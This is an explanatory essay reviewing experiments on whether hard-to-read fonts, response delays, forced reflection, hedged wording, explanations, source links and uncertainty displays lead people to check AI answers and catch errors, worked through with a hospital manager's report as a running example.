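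In 2018 a team of psychologists, marketing researchers and designers released Sans Forgetica, a font with backward-slanting, broken letters meant to aid memory. Newspapers and radio programmes covered it widely, although the team had not published its experiments in a peer-reviewed journal. In the first experiment, 96 students remembered 69% of the word pairs they saw in the new font and 68% of those in an ordinary one. In the second, 303 students remembered 57% of the information in passages set in Sans Forgetica and 50% in passages set in Arial.

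Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, tried to reproduce these results. They first confirmed that people find Sans Forgetica harder to read than Arial, though not by much (3.04 against 2.32 on a seven-point scale). Then they tested memory in three experiments:

| What people had to remember | People | Sans Forgetica | Arial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 156 | 40% | 51% |
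| Facts from passages | 300 | 75% | 73% |
| Concepts from passages | 275 | 38% | 37% |

The word pairs appeared for only a tenth of a second, so people may have had trouble reading the broken letters in time. They read the passages at their own pace, and their results for those were nearly the same in both fonts. The intervals are consistent with a benefit of at most about four percentage points.

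In 2015, Meyer and colleagues thought that hard-to-read fonts probably help memory but not reasoning. However, *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined 39 experiments and found an average effect on memory close to zero. *Null and Void* (2021) identifies errors in how Xie and colleagues coded the studies and calculated effect sizes, so their exact estimate is unreliable. The later experiments by Taylor and colleagues also suggest that hard-to-read fonts have little effect on memory.

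### Why difficulty may not lead to thought

A person can read more slowly without reasoning more deeply. In the four experiments that timed people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, they typically took 53 seconds with hard-to-read print and 50 with clear print. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may spend the extra seconds making out the words or wondering why the print is so bad. One of their team measured people's pupils, which tend to widen during mental effort, and found no difference between the fonts.

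Meyer and colleagues also suggest that people may use the extra time to defend the answer they already have. This would explain why they answer more slowly without becoming more accurate or less confident, but it doesn't explain the finding about pupils. Only people with the highest scores on the reasoning test took longer, a result that Meyer and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret.

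Reading difficult print also takes effort that a person could have spent on checking. The checking inequality gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If a mistake in a ward figure would cost £100, a check costs £4 and the manager has a 60% chance of finding the mistake, checking is worthwhile when she thinks the chance of an error is above 6.7%. If hard print slows the check and raises its cost to £5, the threshold rises to 8.3%, so the print would have to make her more suspicious just to offset the extra work.

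A manager might instead ignore whatever is hard to read. Shah and Oppenheimer (2007) found in *Easy does it* that people gave a consumer review less weight when its font was less clear. Giving a figure less weight doesn't check whether it is right, and readers would discount a blurred but correct figure as much as a blurred, invented one. Mohsenin found in a thesis on consumer choice that people who had difficulty processing product information relied more on shortcuts such as brand and recommendations. A manager who gives up on a faint table might similarly trust the report because of the name on its cover, which is the opposite of what the alarm theory predicts.

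For the alarm to work, people also have to mistake the difficulty of the print for the difficulty of the problem. They may not make this mistake if they can see where the difficulty comes from. In one of the smaller experiments by Korn and colleagues, participants read in advance that the font might be hard to read, and the framing effect in the disease example was 28 points in the hard font and 8 points in the clear one. In the two experiments without a warning, the effect was smaller in the hard font. The contrast was statistically significant (*p* = .018), but Korn and colleagues looked for it only after they had the results.

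This is a problem for anyone who wants to use hard-to-read print deliberately. Slightly awkward print may not feel difficult enough to matter, but if the print is obviously bad, readers can tell that it is causing the difficulty. If the manager's report arrived in pale grey italics, she would probably blame whoever had formatted it and might change the font.

### Where it might still work

Supporters of hard fonts have suggested several conditions that might explain the mixed results, mostly in research on learning. One is how hard the font is to read. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Seufert and others in which a moderately hard font seemed slightly better for learning than easier or harder ones. The delay after studying may also matter. Weissgerber and Reinhard found that the benefit was most pronounced after two weeks, much longer than the few minutes Taylor and colleagues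 allowed. *Testing Expectancy, but not Judgements of Learning, Moderate the Disfluency Effect* (2018) also reports that the effect depends on whether people expect a test.

A third proposal concerns working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Lehmann and colleagues reported in 2016 that students with more working memory remembered and understood more of a hard-to-read text, as one would expect if deciphering the letters uses up that capacity. But their analysis included only 47 people, and a later replication with 96 did not find this pattern.

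Some of these conditions may be real, but when many small studies each test several, a few will seem to matter by chance. The results of the 17 experiments using the Cognitive Reflection Test differ by about as much as chance alone would produce, which leaves little variation for such conditions to explain. Remembering text better also would not necessarily help people check it. If the manager remembered the 38% more clearly because she had struggled to read it, she would be no closer to knowing whether it was right.

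Almost all of this research is about how the letters look. Clumsy sentences and unfamiliar words could affect readers differently, because they are harder to attribute to the printing. The transcription software in the Harvard Business Review article is also a special case, because finding a misheard word takes close attention to each word more than it takes reasoning. Slower reading might help with that. The Moses question is the nearest test, and its result is not encouraging, but it involved one short sentence that people had no particular reason to distrust. A direct test would be to give people the same faulty transcript in either a clear or a hard-to-read font and count the errors they correct.

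## Which changes to AI output lead people to check more?

Hard-to-read print slows a reader as much over a correct figure as over an invented one, so it doesn't help her find errors. If the 38% in the hospital manager's report had been marked "no source found by the model", she would know which figure to check first. Hedges, highlighted phrases and visible contradictions can also help, if they appear more often beside wrong claims than beside right ones.

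Making people more careful can have three separate effects: they may check more, catch more errors, and reject more correct answers, which researchers call underreliance. Someone who rejects everything an AI system writes will never accept a mistake, but will also lose every correct answer. Few experiments measure all three effects.

### Delays and pauses

A slow answer might give people time to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each answer. Participants used it for writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email to a friend considering a career change. The same model wrote all the answers, so their quality did not depend on the delay.

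The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text, but it raised their ratings of the answers' thoughtfulness, from 5.76 out of 7 after a 2-second wait to 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time themselves, for example to plan their next question. Tan and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone caught errors, but a delay that makes an answer seem more thoughtful is at least as likely to reassure people as to alarm them.

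People can also take a delay as a sign that something is wrong. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that people trusted a robot less, and relied less on its answers, when they had to wait longer for them. But people can rely less on an answer without checking it more, and a delay would reduce reliance on correct answers as much as on wrong ones.

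A pause may be more useful after the answer appears, because the reader then has something to examine. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people answer 30 questions with a simulated AI. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, made a final choice, learned what was correct, and then rated their trust in the AI.

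When the AI's diagnosis was wrong and differed from their own, doctors switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. Forcing a ten-second pause after the advice, only when trust was high, reduced overreliance. Making people wait before the advice when their trust was low did not reduce underreliance.

Srinivasan and Thomason had more success changing what people saw than changing the timing. They showed people reasons against the AI's answer when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low, which cut inappropriate reliance, both too much and too little, by up to 38%. This would be hard to do in a real product because it requires a measure of each user's trust. The researchers asked people about their trust after every question, and could not infer it from behaviour alone accurately enough to replace asking.

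### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that require people to think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier research, the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

In the best-known early comparison, published in 2021, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

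When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion straight away and 48% if they faced one of the obstacles. The obstacles also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the obstacles restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

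Across all the meals, the two groups with AI did about equally well, at 56% and 57%. Since the obstacles helped when the AI was wrong, they must have hurt a little when it was right. Judging from the averages, people found the right ingredient in roughly 67% of those cases with an obstacle and 72% without one, so the obstacles probably led them to reject some good advice.

The evidence that people disliked the obstacles is weaker than is usually suggested. They rated the versions with obstacles as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they were not reliably less willing to use them. A bigger problem may be that the obstacles reliably helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

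Later research suggests that requiring people to think is less dependable than it first seemed. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which this requirement made people more likely to defer to automated advice, and other work in which doctors grew tired of alerts. If a hospital's software made the manager justify every figure she accepted, she might soon type "looks fine" without reading. Because the requirement would apply to every figure, it would give her no more reason to doubt the 38% than the figures around it.

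### Hedged wording

A hedge can mark a particular answer as doubtful. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but sampling error could not produce a range that wide.

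Hedges have a smaller effect when a full answer follows them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, build on an experiment from 2023 in which 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most of them had an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and everyone could search the web. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half opened with an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The share of questions that people got right was:

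| | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 44% | 52% | 92% | 89% |
| Impersonal hedges | 33% | 48% | 95% | 83% |

Both kinds of hedge helped people catch errors but also led them to reject some correct answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Hedging did not reliably change how often people clicked the links in the AI's answers.

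The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no guide to which answers were wrong. Any improvement had to come from what people did next, such as searching or thinking again. This limits how useful such hedges can be. If *q* is the share of answers that are wrong, a first-person hedge raises accuracy only when:

8.4 × *q* > 3.0 × (1 − *q*)

The numbers are the percentage points gained when the AI is wrong and lost when it is right. The hedge does more good than harm when *q*, the share of answers that are wrong, is above about 26%. For the impersonal version, the threshold is about 43%. These thresholds are rough, because the estimates behind them are imprecise and a missed error may do more harm than a rejected correct answer. On many tasks, current models are wrong much less often than this, so a hedge would have to appear mainly on the doubtful answers to help overall.

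People without AI got 74% of the questions right. Those with unhedged AI answers got 64%, and first-person hedges raised this to 73%. So the hedges roughly made up for the accuracy lost by using an AI that was wrong half the time.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations and links to sources seem likely to help people check AI answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, giving 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

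| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When people saw both an explanation and sources, they accepted about as many wrong answers as when they saw the answer alone.

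Explanations also seem to satisfy curiosity. When the AI was right, 71% of people who saw only the answer wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation and 13% of those who saw an explanation and sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) similarly found that people consulted the underlying evidence less when they had a written explanation, although they turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. A fluent explanation with no obvious fault would not prompt them to look at the evidence.

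In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, so the links may account for only part of the difference. Even after opening a source, most people accepted the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

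Three of the 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave its population as about 213 million out of South America's 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. They did not open sources detectably more often when the explanation contradicted itself, so they probably caught the extra errors by reading the answer.

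The contradictions came from only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. None of the correct answers contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from the experiment how many correct answers people would reject over a harmless slip. And 70% of people still accepted an answer whose own numbers refuted it. The professionals in Friedman and colleagues' study also missed many conclusions that clashed with the reasoning above them. Software could point out contradictions that are already in a report. If the manager's report put the turnover cost at 38% of salary on one page and 25% on another, a note linking the two would help her more than an edit that made them agree.

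### Showing where the model is unsure

An AI system can also display its uncertainty separately from its wording. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three such displays. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, four of which were wrong. One group saw the answers with no display. A second saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability. A third saw a diagram that broke each answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. The fourth saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Everyone could open links or use a search panel.

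| | No display | Shaded words | Diagram | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 83% | 89% | 82% | 77% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 52% | 57% | 52% | 55% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |
| Questions answered correctly | 66% | 65% | 65% | 62% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading words didn't lead people to check more, but it raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with similar increases for right and wrong answers. Some participants used the shading to decide what to look up, while others called it "visual noise". One problem may be that a word's probability depends both on whether the claim is true and on how many other words would have fitted. A model could give "large" a lower probability because "big" would fit too, yet give a high probability to the words of a common misconception.

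The single score made people less confident in their own answers but did not clearly change how often they agreed with the AI or checked it. The diagram also lowered their confidence, and it reduced checking. With the diagram, people opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when there was no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. This may have been partly sensible, because people with the diagram ran searches on 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones, a difference that did not reliably appear without a display. They may have skipped mostly unnecessary searches, which would explain why checking less did not detectably reduce their accuracy. But the questions were so hard that checking seldom helped anyone, so the same drop in checking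 might do more harm on questions that a search could settle.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. In their own experiment, run in June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 Americans one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw one of these indicators: a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or sources combined with confident or doubtful wording.

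The indicators had small effects on how people judged the answers. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. The gap between right and wrong answers was almost exactly the same, also 3.77 against 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust, but the manager usually won't learn this. The experiment recorded only impressions, so it can't show whether a low-confidence label would have led anyone to look for a source.

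### How reassurance replaces checking

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight regular AI users. One said that a confidence label would help decide "how much research I should put in myself", as designers hope. But the same person thought that a link made it seem as though the AI had done research. Another took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". In the checking inequality, a link or a high confidence rating lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of error, and can do so even if the system has checked nothing.

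Warnings can also reassure people, because a reader may assume that anything without a warning is safe. Suppose the manager's report contains 100 figures, 10 of them wrong. As in the earlier example, each check costs £4 and finds 60% of errors, and an error that gets through costs £100. Without warnings, every figure has a 10% chance of being wrong, so it is worth checking them all. She spends £400 and misses four errors on average, for a total cost of £800.

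Now suppose the software flags 20 figures and she checks only those. What happens depends on how good the flags are:

| | Errors among the flagged figures | Cost of checking | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags, checks everything | – | £400 | 4.0 | £800 |
| Good flags | 6 of 10 | £80 | 6.4 | £720 |
| Random flags | 2 of 10 | £80 | 8.8 | £960 |

With good flags, an unflagged figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, which is too low to justify a £4 check. She is right to skip those figures and ends up £80 better off, even though more errors get through than before. Random flags would look the same to her, so she would treat the unflagged figures as safe. But those figures are as risky as they were without flags, so she would end up worse off than if there were none.

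The same problem affects displays that are accurate in tests. Zhang and colleagues set their evidence display by hand, so it was always right, but their automatic score was barely more accurate than guessing. A reader who had learned to trust the hand-set display would have had no way to notice if the automatic score had replaced it.

Telling the manager how many errors the flags miss might help. A note that about one in 20 unflagged figures is wrong would let her weigh the risk of an error against the time a check would take. She could still decide to trace the 38% because the whole recommendation depends on it. None of these experiments tested such a note. The error rate would also have to be accurate for reports like hers, so someone would first have to check a sample of the unflagged figures.
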